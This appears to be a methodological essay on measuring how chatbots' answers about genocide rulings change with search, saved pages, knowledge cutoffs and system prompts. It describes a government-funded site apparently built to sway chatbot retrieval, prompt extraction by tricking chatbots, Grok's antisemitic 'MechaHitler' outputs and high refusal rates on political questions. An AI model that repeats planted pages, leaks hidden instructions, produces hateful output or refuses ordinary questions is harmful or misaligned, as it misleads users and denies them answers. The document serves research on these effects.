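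The chatbots chose the right option 88.1% of the time on average, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The multiple-choice format helped them. In a test on a separate day, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70% when the researchers removed the options and asked for free text.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types. The examples in the table are invented to show what each type might look like in an answer about genocide.

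| Error type | Share of errors | What it could look like in an answer about genocide |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search finds nothing on the Myanmar judgment, and the answer calls the case pending |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search finds a page on an earlier stage of the Myanmar case, and the answer reports that instead |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | Mainly a problem for multiple-choice scoring |
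| Inference override | 8.2% | A page reports the judgment, but the answer repeats that the Court has never held a state responsible for committing genocide |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The answer attributes the finding against Myanmar to the case against Israel |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The answer gives the nine votes for the finding as votes against it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The answer presents an article from 2023 as the current position |
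| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | "A plausible right to protection from genocide" becomes "plausible genocide" |

The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. When a chatbot found a suitable page, it nearly always extracted the right fact. The exact shares are less certain, because all three models chose the same label for only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each chose a different label, so a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. A search can also fail because the chatbot's model wrote a poor query. The error types that matter most for genocide may also be rare in general news, since few BBC stories depend on a qualifier as heavily as the January 2024 order does.

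The chatbots drew on different sources. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Grok 4 cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1% and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited one, although every question came from a BBC article. The BBC restricts automated copying and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions, so chatbots from companies that comply will cite it less. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, evidently from other sources.

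A report on a ruling can therefore reach one chatbot but not another. If an AI company signed or lost a licence with the BBC, its chatbot's answers on Gaza could shift even if nothing had happened in court. English Wikipedia was the most cited source, so an edit to the opening of one article could affect several chatbots at once.

Retrieval only partly protects against questions with a false premise. In a smaller test on four of the chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each question, such as the organisation behind a figure. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64 of 100 cases. The sample was small and covered four days of English-language news. The question "Why did the ICJ find Israel guilty of genocide?" has the same kind of false premise, and people might well ask it after misreading a headline about Myanmar.

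### Switching search off

The simplest test is to ask the same model snapshot the same question with search off and with search on. Researchers keep everything else that they control the same, including the system prompt, and alternate the two kinds of run over the same hours. The difference in verdict rates is the effect of offering search.

Suzgun and colleagues ran such a comparison on their questions from the US and Canada. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The models still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, partly because guessing gets one in five right and partly because their training data often covers some of the people and places in a new story. These figures don't carry over to verdicts on genocide. A model needs search to get yesterday's football score,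 but it can produce a verdict on Gaza from its training data, and the retrieved pages may or may not change it.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's main interface, the Responses API, and Anthropic's API both search the web only if the request includes a search tool. OpenAI's tool has a separate setting that stops it from fetching live pages, but this doesn't switch search off, because the tool still returns stored results. The older preview version of OpenAI's tool ignores this setting and searches the live web. Anthropic's tool comes in three versions, and the researcher should use the same one throughout, since the newer ones filter results and the oldest doesn't.

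Switching search on gives the model a description of the search tool as well as web pages, and it adds citations to the answer, which Anthropic's tool always includes. A model writing in the style of a sourced summary may favour "a UN commission has concluded" over "yes", whatever the sources contain. The verdict rate could therefore fall when search is on, even if the pages alone would raise it.

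A dummy search can help separate these effects. Both companies let developers restrict searches to a list of websites, so a researcher could allow only a gardening site. The model would have the search tool and its instructions but would find nothing on genocide. The comparison is imperfect because a model that finds nothing may become more cautious. But if the verdict rate is the same with the dummy search as with search off, the tool's instructions are unlikely to explain much of the difference between answers with normal search and answers without it.

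A search-off test on one day also can't show that a ruling changed anything. If the verdict rate on 20 November is 30% without search and 55% with it, the rate with search may already have been 55% for months. The researcher needs the same two figures from before the ruling. If they were 30% and 40%, the effect of search grew from 10 points to 25 while the search-off rate stayed the same. A rise in the search-off rate would suggest that something else had changed, such as the date in the system prompt or the supposedly fixed snapshot. Suzgun and colleagues warn that companies can update indexes, ranking, safety filters and even weights without changing the model name.

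### Forcing a search

A model that has a search tool may not use it, so the test above can understate what reading the pages does. In an invented example, offering search raises the verdict rate from 30% to 42%, and 60% of the runs with the offer actually search. If the offer makes no difference to the other 40%, the whole rise of 12 points comes from the runs that searched:

effect per searching run = 12 / 0.60 = 20 points

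Statisticians make the same correction in medical trials where some patients never take the drug. The correction increases both the estimated effect and its uncertainty. With 200 answers in each group, the 95% interval is about 3 to 21 points for the 12-point estimate and about 4 to 36 points for the 20-point estimate.

The result also assumes that offering the search tool has no effect by itself. Suppose that having the tool makes the model more guarded and lowers the verdict rate by 5 points, averaged over all runs, before it retrieves any pages. The pages must then have raised the rate by 17 points to produce a net increase of 12. That gives 17 / 0.60, or about 28 points per searching run.

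Comparing the runs that searched with the runs that didn't can mislead, because the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the retrieved pages. Suppose half the questions ask for the chatbot's view and half ask about court rulings. On the questions about its view, 30% of runs search and 60% give a verdict, whether or not they search. On the questions about rulings, 90% search and 10% give a verdict, again regardless of searching. Overall, 60% of the runs search, as before. The verdict rate is 22.5% in the runs that searched and about 54% in the others, so searching appears to lower it by 31 points even though it has no effect.

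Forcing a search in every run removes this problem but may give a different figure. If forced search raised the verdict rate by 15 points overall, and by 20 points in the 60% of runs that would have searched anyway, the other 40% gained only 7.5 points (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 15). The 12-point effect of offering search is still the relevant figure for claims about what users of a product see, because many of them get an answer without a search. If the share of runs that search dropped from 60% to 30%, that effect would fall to about 6 points even if the pages didn't change.

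Whether a developer can force a search depends on the model. OpenAI's tool_choice setting controls the use of tools. But in *Gpt5 and forced web search*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer reported that GPT-5 rejected an instruction to use the search tool and accepted only "auto", which leaves the choice to the model. A reply in another thread, *Responses API allowed_tools tool_choice parameter now failing for GPT-5*, said that "required" should force GPT-5 models to use a tool. A user answered that only "auto" had worked on Microsoft's version of the service. OpenAI also offers gpt-5-search-api, a model that searches before every answer. Comparing it with an ordinary model would not reliably isolate the effect of search, because the weights may also differ.

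A developer can use the system prompt to encourage Claude to search, or ask for a search in the question. Both methods add words that the search-off runs either lack or can't act on, so they are a weaker test than a setting that doesn't change the text.

The researcher should check whether each run searched the web and whether the search succeeded. OpenAI's responses contain an entry for each search, and Anthropic's contain a count. Anthropic's API reports a request as successful even when the search inside it has failed, for instance because the developer had exceeded a rate limit. A script that doesn't check for search errors could therefore count such a run as a search even though the model received no pages.

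### Replaying saved pages

A search run today cannot reproduce the web as it was on 15 September 2025, because some pages have disappeared and others have new text at the same address. Replay avoids this problem if someone saved the pages at the time.

The researcher asks the question with live search shortly before an expected ruling and again shortly after it, and saves every page the chatbot consulted. Later, with search switched off, the researcher gives one snapshot the question and the earlier pages, records the answers, and then repeats the test on the same snapshot with the later pages and the same question and instructions. If the verdict rate is 40% with the earlier pages and 55% with the later ones, the 15-point difference is due to the pages, apart from chance, because nothing else differed.

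Saving the pages is difficult. OpenAI's API can return the addresses of all the pages the model consulted, often more than the answer cites, but addresses don't preserve the pages' contents. Anthropic's API returns the text of the results in encrypted form, which a developer can send back to continue the conversation but can't read or edit. It provides at most 150 characters of each cited passage in plain text. The Gemini models in the Stanford audit cited pages through redirect links that work when a person clicks on them but that the researchers could not resolve automatically. An outsider therefore has to download the pages separately, preferably on the same day.

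Even then, the saved page may contain much more than the extract the model received. Turning off the filtering in Anthropic's tool reduces the difference, but only the companies can replay the exact input, if they kept it.

The date in the system prompt also matters. If it is 15 September 2025 and a page reports an event on the 16th, the model may treat the page as an error. Using a later date for both sets of pages solves this but makes the earlier pages look stale, which could produce a more cautious answer. A difference that appears under only one of these two arrangements is unreliable.

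One saved set of search results per date isn't enough, because two searches on the same day can return different pages. Generating 170 answers from a single set would measure the effect of those pages precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other users got similar pages. Running 17 searches per date and generating ten answers from each set would be more informative for the same number of answers. The researcher would then have to account for the fact that answers based on the same pages tend to resemble one another, because a test that treats all 170 answers as independent would overstate the certainty.

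Smaller substitutions can show which content in the pages affects the answer. The researcher might keep the later set but remove every page that reports the ruling, or replace the Court's press release with an opinion column about it. If the verdict rate rises only with the column, the model was responding to the column's argument rather than to the ruling itself.

Replay with a fixed set of pages begins after the search, so it would miss the effect if a ruling made a chatbot search more often or write different queries. The saved pages are still useful because a researcher can later combine them with an old system prompt or another snapshot.

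### How far supplied arguments move a model

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, used a method close to replay, with arguments in place of news. They took 107 contested issues in American public life from Britannica's ProCon website, along with 517 arguments for and 498 against. They wrote six neutral versions of each question and asked the model to choose one of two positions. The model chose first with no arguments in its input, then with arguments from one side only, with three from one side and one from the other, and with equal numbers from both. They ran every combination 15 times, or 105,930 prompts for each of five models. Four more models answered only the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

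Supplied text could move a model from one extreme to the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it in 97.2% of answers when given only arguments against. Mixed arguments moved it less. It supported removal in 93.3% of answers when arguments in favour outnumbered those against three to one, and opposed it in 59.4% when the ratio was reversed.

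To summarise such shifts, Triedman and Shmatikov gave each model a score from 0 to 100. An arrangement of arguments adds to the score only if it flips the model's most common position, and it then adds

weight × |p_c − p_0|

where p_0 is the share of answers taking a position without arguments and p_c is the share with them. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one and 3 for balanced ones. If support falls from 67% to 14% with three arguments against and one in favour, this adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 before scaling. On all 107 issues the scores ran from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten most disputed issues Grok 3 had the highest, at 10.58.

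These scores look low compared with the statues example, largely because the formula counts a shift from 95% to 60% as zero, since the majority stays on the same side. Many models also started from a firm position. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side before the model saw any argument.

Two of the findings show why a replay could be badly misleading if it compared answers with pages against answers without them. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of answers when the input contained no arguments, and its rates were similar on several other political issues. The refusals disappeared once the input contained arguments, even balanced ones. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of the time without pages, and that half of its remaining answers call an event genocide. The verdict rate is 10%. If balanced pages end the refusals and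 half of the answers still contain the verdict, the rate rises to 50%, although the pages have not shifted the model toward the verdict. Comparing answers based on earlier pages with answers based on later ones avoids this problem, because the model has something to read in both cases.

A single dissenting argument could also change the answers greatly. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in every answer when it was given only arguments against the law. When the arguments included one in favour, opposition fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one issue on which a single argument shifted the answers by more than 50 points. A small change in ranking that replaces one page with another could therefore affect the answers more than the ruling itself, which is another reason to save many sets of pages.

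Newer models may behave differently from those MillStone tested, and its forced choice probably exaggerates how much answers change, because a chatbot that can answer "no court has decided" can keep that answer when the arguments change. MillStone's texts also argued for one side, whereas a news report of a ruling mostly supplies a fact. MillStone makes it believable that retrieved pages have a large effect on chatbots' verdicts on genocide, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect.

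### Pages written for chatbots

The web can also change because someone wants chatbots to answer differently. In August 2026 Politico reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website whose articles seemed written for chatbots to find. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reports that the site published more than 100 unsigned articles within a week, with titles such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) cites a disclaimer on the site stating that the advertising firm Piro created it on behalf of the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that Israel had hired his firm "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation.

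Israel had tried to influence chatbots before. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* describes a contract with another American firm, Clock Tower, that also covered ChatGPT. Gizmodo calls the technique generative engine optimization, after the older practice of writing pages to rank well in search engines, and notes that many others use it too.

When assembling pages for a replay, the date printed on an article does not establish when a search engine could first have found it. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is dated 26 June, with a note of an update on 6 August. The US Justice Department's unit for registering foreign agents received a copy, along with other articles, on 7 August. But 404 Media, writing after Politico's report of 14 August, described the institute as less than a month old.

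The evidence of an effect is much weaker. In its own tests, Piro found that ChatGPT and other chatbots drew on the articles, but the firm had an interest in that result. Novara Media put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, and none of them used Hanover as a source. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover when asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral in the world, a question close to the title of one of the articles. The AI Incident Database records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in reply to neutral questions. These results can all be true, because a chatbot's answers vary with random sampling and with the wording of the question.

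None of the tests compared answers with and without the articles. A chatbot can cite a page and give the answer it would have given anyway, or cite a page to disagree with it. A researcher could use OpenAI's option to block particular websites and see whether the verdict rate changed without Hanover. Another page would then take Hanover's place, so the result would depend partly on the replacement. In a replay, the researcher can choose the replacement, such as an article of the same length on the same question from an established newspaper.

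How often such pages get through probably varies by company. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi, et al., 2026) examined 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan, collected in May 2026, and classified every cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Social media platforms and privately owned sites counted as easy, news media as harder, and government and academic sites as hardest. The parties' own sites formed a separate group. Easy sources made up 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations in the United States and 17.2% in Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on news media, which supplied 59.3% of its citations in the United States.

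How often the chatbots cited official sources also depended on the subject. For questions about the governing Republicans, the party's own sites supplied 0.9% of citations from Claude and Gemini each, and 10.3% from GPT-5. For the other American parties, the shares were 21.3% for Claude, 19.8% for Gemini and 86.8% for GPT-5. Mochizuki and Noguchi suggest that other pages displace a party's own when a lot is written about it, although the US Green Party did not fit this pattern. Something similar could happen after a ruling on genocide, when commentary quickly outnumbers the court's own documents.

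Their figures measure exposure, and they did not plant any pages. GPT-5's near-zero share of easy sources also seems at odds with the tests in which ChatGPT cited Hanover. The questions were different, and the models may have been too. The way sources were classified could also explain the discrepancy. The researchers had two language models sort publishers by web address and registration details, and settled disagreements by hand. A site with the name of a policy institute might have ended up in a harder category than a personal blog, although its owner can publish on it just as freely.

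## Knowledge cutoffs and what a newer model knows

With search off, a chatbot's information about a ruling depends on its knowledge cutoff, which an operator can't move to a later date after a major news event. Training spreads the influence of the training text across the model's weights, so the company has to train the model further or replace it to add the event.

A prompt can't reliably move a model's knowledge cutoff back. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions to answer as if an earlier cutoff applied, for example by asking who the US president is with a simulated cutoff in 2022. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) puts the success rate at only about 19% for knowledge causally related to a later event, in models that don't reason before answering. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which orders the model to assume that it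 never learned of anything after the chosen date.

A newer model may call an event genocide more often because of newer data or because of retraining on contested questions, and one release can bring both. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page that compares several models, lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, and its *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic (2026) also tested both models with 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political perspectives. Through the API, it judged 86.2% of the pairs even-handed for Sonnet 5 and 97.9% for Sonnet 5.5. A difference between their answers about Gaza could therefore come from the five extra months of news, from the change in how the model treats political subjects, or from both.

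### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the cutoff date its company publishes. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff in *Dated Data* and defined it separately for each source of text. For Wikipedia, it is the date of the version that the model fits best.

To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version, using

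perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. Text that resembles the training data tends to have a low perplexity, so the month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

The effective cutoff could be years earlier than the stated one. The developers of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best fitted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and his co-authors searched the training data and found two reasons. New copies of the web contain a lot of old text, including old Wikipedia articles that other sites had reposted, and over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023. The software meant to delete duplicates also missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. For New York Times articles, which editors seldom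 rewrite, the effective cutoff matched the stated one.

Later work suggests that a single date oversimplifies what even one model knows. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the Wikipedia measurement to five more models. It also asked small OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. The same model gave current answers to some questions and outdated answers to others.

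Training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years afterward. Suppose a company stops collecting text on 31 December 2026. Its data will contain six weeks of writing about the Myanmar judgment, seven years of writing that describes the case as pending, and nearly two decades of statements that the ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide. A model trained on that data may still repeat the older claim, even though the data includes the judgment.

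Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models. The training data cutoff is when the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which Anthropic considers a model's knowledge "most extensive and reliable". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reliable cutoff of August 2025 and a training cutoff of January 2026. The UN Commission's report of September 2025 falls between them, so only a test can show whether the model has information about it. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model, and not always the same kind. It says Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025, which is its reliable cutoff, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, which is its training cutoff. A researcher who read only that page would wrongly conclude that Sonnet 4.6 could have no information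 about the report.

### Probing with dated facts

Most closed products don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, but anyone can ask them questions. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose events whose details nobody could have known beforehand. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score suddenly dropped.

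Grok 4's scores fell in November 2024 and again in January 2025, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell in September 2023, although its stated cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and his colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it in stages, with less data on the later period.

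A model's answer about its own cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found similar mismatches between the individual facts models reported knowing and those they got right.

Since effective cutoffs differ between subjects, a model's knowledge of football results says little about its knowledge of genocide cases. The probes should come from the same field as the question under study, and they should concern facts that nobody disputes. These could serve:

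| Date | Probe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Did the ICJ accept Myanmar's preliminary objections? | No |
| September 2025 | How many of the Convention's five acts did the UN Commission find in Gaza? | Four |
| January 2026 | When did the ICJ hear the merits of the Myanmar case? | January 2026 |
| November 2026 | How did the judges vote on whether Myanmar had committed genocide? | Nine to six |

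Outlook India gives the July 2022 and January 2026 dates. The table is far too short for real use, because a model can guess the answers. Fifteen judges can produce only eight different majorities, so a model trained on nothing about the judgment will sometimes answer "nine to six". Figures that look harder to guess can be worse test items. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports that the judges cited an estimate of up to 2,109 dead children under five. That estimate must have existed before the ruling, so a model could have learned it earlier.

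Refusals also make it hard to tell what a model knows, because a model may decline to answer even when it has the fact. Companies train some models to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff, and Grok 4's refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% across its two drops. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if the model will answer them. On 20 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random gets ten or more right about 1.4% of the time.

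A model can also have learned a fact but not use it in its answers. Phan and Nguyen studied this with Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which merged 63 provinces into 34. At least 20 of the 67 models they tested had learned about the reform, meaning that they usually named the new province when the question mentioned it. But when the question only gave an old address and asked for the province, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised that share to 100% for some of them.

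A plain probe can therefore make an up-to-date model look outdated. A probe that names the event can make an outdated model look current, because it gives away part of the answer. MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province without a hint, but it did so 43% of the time when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing which neighbour had absorbed the old province. When the question added only a date, the rate stayed below 10%. The best compromise is probably a dated probe, such as "As of December 2026, has the ICJ held any state responsible for committing genocide?", alongside the plain version, which shows what users would get.

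### When an event can reach the weights

The cutoff leads to a prediction about timing. With search off and nothing about the event in the input, a chatbot can't report a ruling until the company releases a model trained on text from after the ruling. The wait has two parts:

wait = (ruling to next cutoff) + (cutoff to release)

The delay between a model's cutoff and its release is usually months by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* reports that it went live in early September, about four months later. Claude Opus 5 was released on 24 July 2026, about two months after its May cutoff. If a company sets a new cutoff every six months and releases each model three months later, a ruling made the day before a cutoff takes three months to appear in a released model, and one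 made the day after takes nine. If the ruling gets little coverage, it can take another six-month cycle to appear.

The four Claude models on Anthropic's late October list have cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's is earlier still. The Myanmar judgment therefore can't be in their training data, unless a company has updated a model's weights without changing its stated cutoff. If the next cutoff falls in December 2026 and the delay before release is again two to four months, the judgment could first appear in answers given with search off between February and April 2027.

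This makes the November probe useful for detecting whether news of the judgment has reached the chatbot. If a chatbot with search supposedly off repeatedly gives the correct vote a week after the judgment, the operator has put the news into the system prompt, search is still running, or someone has updated the weights. If the verdict rate changes that week but the chatbot still fails the probe, training on the judgment is an unlikely cause.

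### The briefing test

Once the newer model is available, the briefing test can estimate how much of the difference between the two models' answers is due to the older model's missing knowledge. The researcher asks the older model the question with search off, then asks again with a short, neutral summary of the ruling in the input. If the older model now answers like the newer one, missing knowledge explains the difference. Any remaining difference points to other training. For the Rohingya question, the summary could read, "On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar was responsible for genocide against the Rohingya. The judgment is final. Myanmar's government calls it unfair."

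In a hypothetical example, the verdict rate is 20% for the older model, 32% for the older model with the summary, and 38% for the newer model. The summary closes 12 points of the 18-point gap between the models, so missing knowledge accounts for two-thirds of the gap and other training for the remaining third.

With 200 answers in each condition, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from −3 to 15 points, so there may be no real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 32% and 38%, the researcher needs nearly 1,000 answers per condition.

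A bigger worry is assuming that a summary in the input has the same effect as a fact learned in training, when Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that its effect is often stronger. Small models that had never learned of the Vietnamese reform answered 71–98% of questions correctly when given a passage describing the new map. Those were factual questions rather than requests for a verdict, but the result shows how strongly a model can rely on text in its input. The effect was weaker when the input also included an old passage, and the same models then gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time.

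The remedy is to give the newer model the summary as well:

| | No summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 32% |
| Newer model | 38% | 46% |

The newer model had already learned of the ruling, so a summary that only supplied missing knowledge would have left its rate at 38%. The extra 8 points must come from something else, such as the prominence of text in the input or the summary prompting the model to use a fact it had already learned. If the summary has the same side effect on the older model, only 4 points of the older model's 12-point increase reflect missing knowledge. The two models still differ by 14 points when given the same summary, so other training could explain most of the gap. Both calculations use the same older-model figures but lead to nearly opposite conclusions, which is a good reason to run all four conditions.

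The wording of the summary can affect the answer too. "The Court found genocide" and "a divided Court found genocide over six dissents" are both accurate, but a model may respond to them differently. Testing several versions, all written before anyone has seen the results, shows how much the wording matters. One version should describe an unrelated ruling of the same length, such as one on a maritime boundary, because some models refuse less often when the input includes any added text. If the boundary ruling raises the older model from 20% to 24%, only 8 of the 12 points come from the news about genocide.

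Even a perfect summary covers only one event. A model with a later cutoff was also trained on months of casualty reports, legal commentary and argument, and some of the difference that appears to come from "other training" may come from that material. A longer briefing on the main events between the two cutoffs would reduce this problem, but it would also contain more wording that people could dispute. The reverse test, in which the newer model is told to ignore the ruling, fails because prompts are poor at suppressing knowledge.

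### A model told today's date

In late November 2026, many chatbots have learned from training that a UN commission found genocide in Gaza in September 2025, but not of the Myanmar judgment. Claude Opus 5.5, with its June 2026 cutoff, has probably learned of the first and can't have learned of the second. With search off and a system prompt giving the date as 25 November 2026, a user might ask it whether the ICJ has ever held a state responsible for committing genocide.

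The answer "no" was correct until six days earlier. A better answer would be that the Court had not done so by mid-2026, but that it heard the Myanmar case in January and may have ruled since. The date makes that answer possible because the model can use it to infer how much time has passed, though not what happened in that time.

Models often fail to make even this limited use of a date. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models that knew of the Vietnamese reform, with reasoning off. Ten of them still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. Putting a date in the question worked much better, especially with reasoning on, when seven of eight models stopped giving only the old province. None of this helps a model that never learned of the event, and a date could make some models more cautious but lead others to guess confidently.

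The date in the system prompt can also change answers unrelated to the news. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some Llama models began to refuse ordinary test questions when the prompt contained an absurd date, such as the year 3846. Plausible dates did not significantly reduce accuracy, but switching between them flipped some individual answers in every model tested. Both models in a briefing test therefore need the same date. As with replayed pages, that date should be later than the ruling.

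The missing judgment can also affect answers about Gaza. A model with a June 2026 cutoff might report the UN Commission's finding accurately, then add as a reason for caution that the ICJ has never held any state responsible for committing genocide. That has been false since 19 November. A later model trained on text about the judgment can no longer accurately give that reason, and it may give a verdict on Gaza more often even though no court has ruled on Gaza. A researcher can test this by giving the older model the Myanmar summary and asking about Gaza. If the older model's verdict rate does not change, the judgment alone is unlikely to explain a higher rate in the later model.

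## System prompts and how to replay old ones

A company can also change a chatbot's answers about genocide overnight by editing the system prompt. The model's answer depends on that text as well as on the question, and companies train their models to follow the instructions in it. In a hypothetical example, a model with no system prompt opens 45% of its answers about Gaza with "Yes". The operator adds an instruction not to give verdicts on disputed events, and the figure drops to 5%, though the model's weights are the same.

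No separate program enforces an instruction in a system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, as saying that models are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". Some answers may therefore not follow an instruction, and an instruction about one subject can affect answers about another.

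Edits to a system prompt take effect quickly because the product's software adds the prompt to every conversation. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, explains that a new prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update.

### What a prompt can contain

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model, reproduces three versions of the prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The two later versions contain the same rules on disputed questions. Claude should be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and may decline to give a yes-or-no answer. It should state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, but it "adds no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested".

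A ruling can change the effect of that last rule even if nobody edits it. Before 19 November, a model applying it would probably have treated the Rohingya question as contested. Afterwards, it might treat the ICJ's final judgment as settling the matter, or it might cite the six dissents and Myanmar's objections and still give no verdict. So an unchanged prompt may still have contributed to a changed answer.

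The prompt can also supply news. All three versions include a notice that the US government imposed export controls on two Claude models in June 2026 and lifted them later that month. According to the notice, these events came after the training data ended, so Claude has no other source for them. An operator could similarly add a sentence about the Myanmar judgment, and the chatbot would report the ruling without web search or a model update.

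Edits with no political purpose may also affect the answers. Between July and October, Anthropic added a paragraph on plain writing that favours "short, direct sentences", which could conceivably make some hedged answers blunter. The main additions between 30 October and 9 November were new model names and a passage on helping people decide how to vote. A researcher could check the method by running the 30 October and 9 November versions on Claude Opus 5. The verdict rate for Gaza should be about the same under both, and a large difference would suggest that the edits had an unexpected side effect or that the test is faulty.

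### Which companies publish their prompts

In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* listed xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies to have made their prompts public. Outsiders have sometimes extracted other companies' prompts by tricking a chatbot into revealing them, but they can't be sure the result is complete or accurate.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used when search is turned on. This gap matters for studies of news events because a new ruling usually reaches users first through chats with search turned on. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, where developers write their own.

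Within those limits, the history is easy to use. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a GitHub archive that Willison built from Anthropic's pages. It stores every published version under its original date and highlights the differences between versions. A program checks for changes once a day. A researcher can find the version for a given week and copy it into an API request.

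Willison also noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe its rules for ending an abusive conversation, although its published prompt no longer mentioned them. According to its reply, its input contained further blocks of instructions on search, citations, memory and other features. This is better evidence than Grok's account of its own suspension, because a model has access to the text in its current input, and Anthropic confirms on its page that unpublished versions exist.

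xAI keeps a public collection of prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the bot that replies to users on X. The files are templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* notes, so the software may have to fill in details before the model receives them. Anthropic's prompts likewise have a placeholder for the current date. Anyone replaying these prompts has to choose what to put there.

The sentence known to be missing from xAI's record described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It dates from July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update on the evening of 7 July to what it called an "upstream code path". KION, a California broadcaster, reports that the update was active for 16 hours and that xAI quoted the instructions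 it blamed. These included the missing sentence and another that asked Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison urged xAI to publish every prompt automatically when it goes live.

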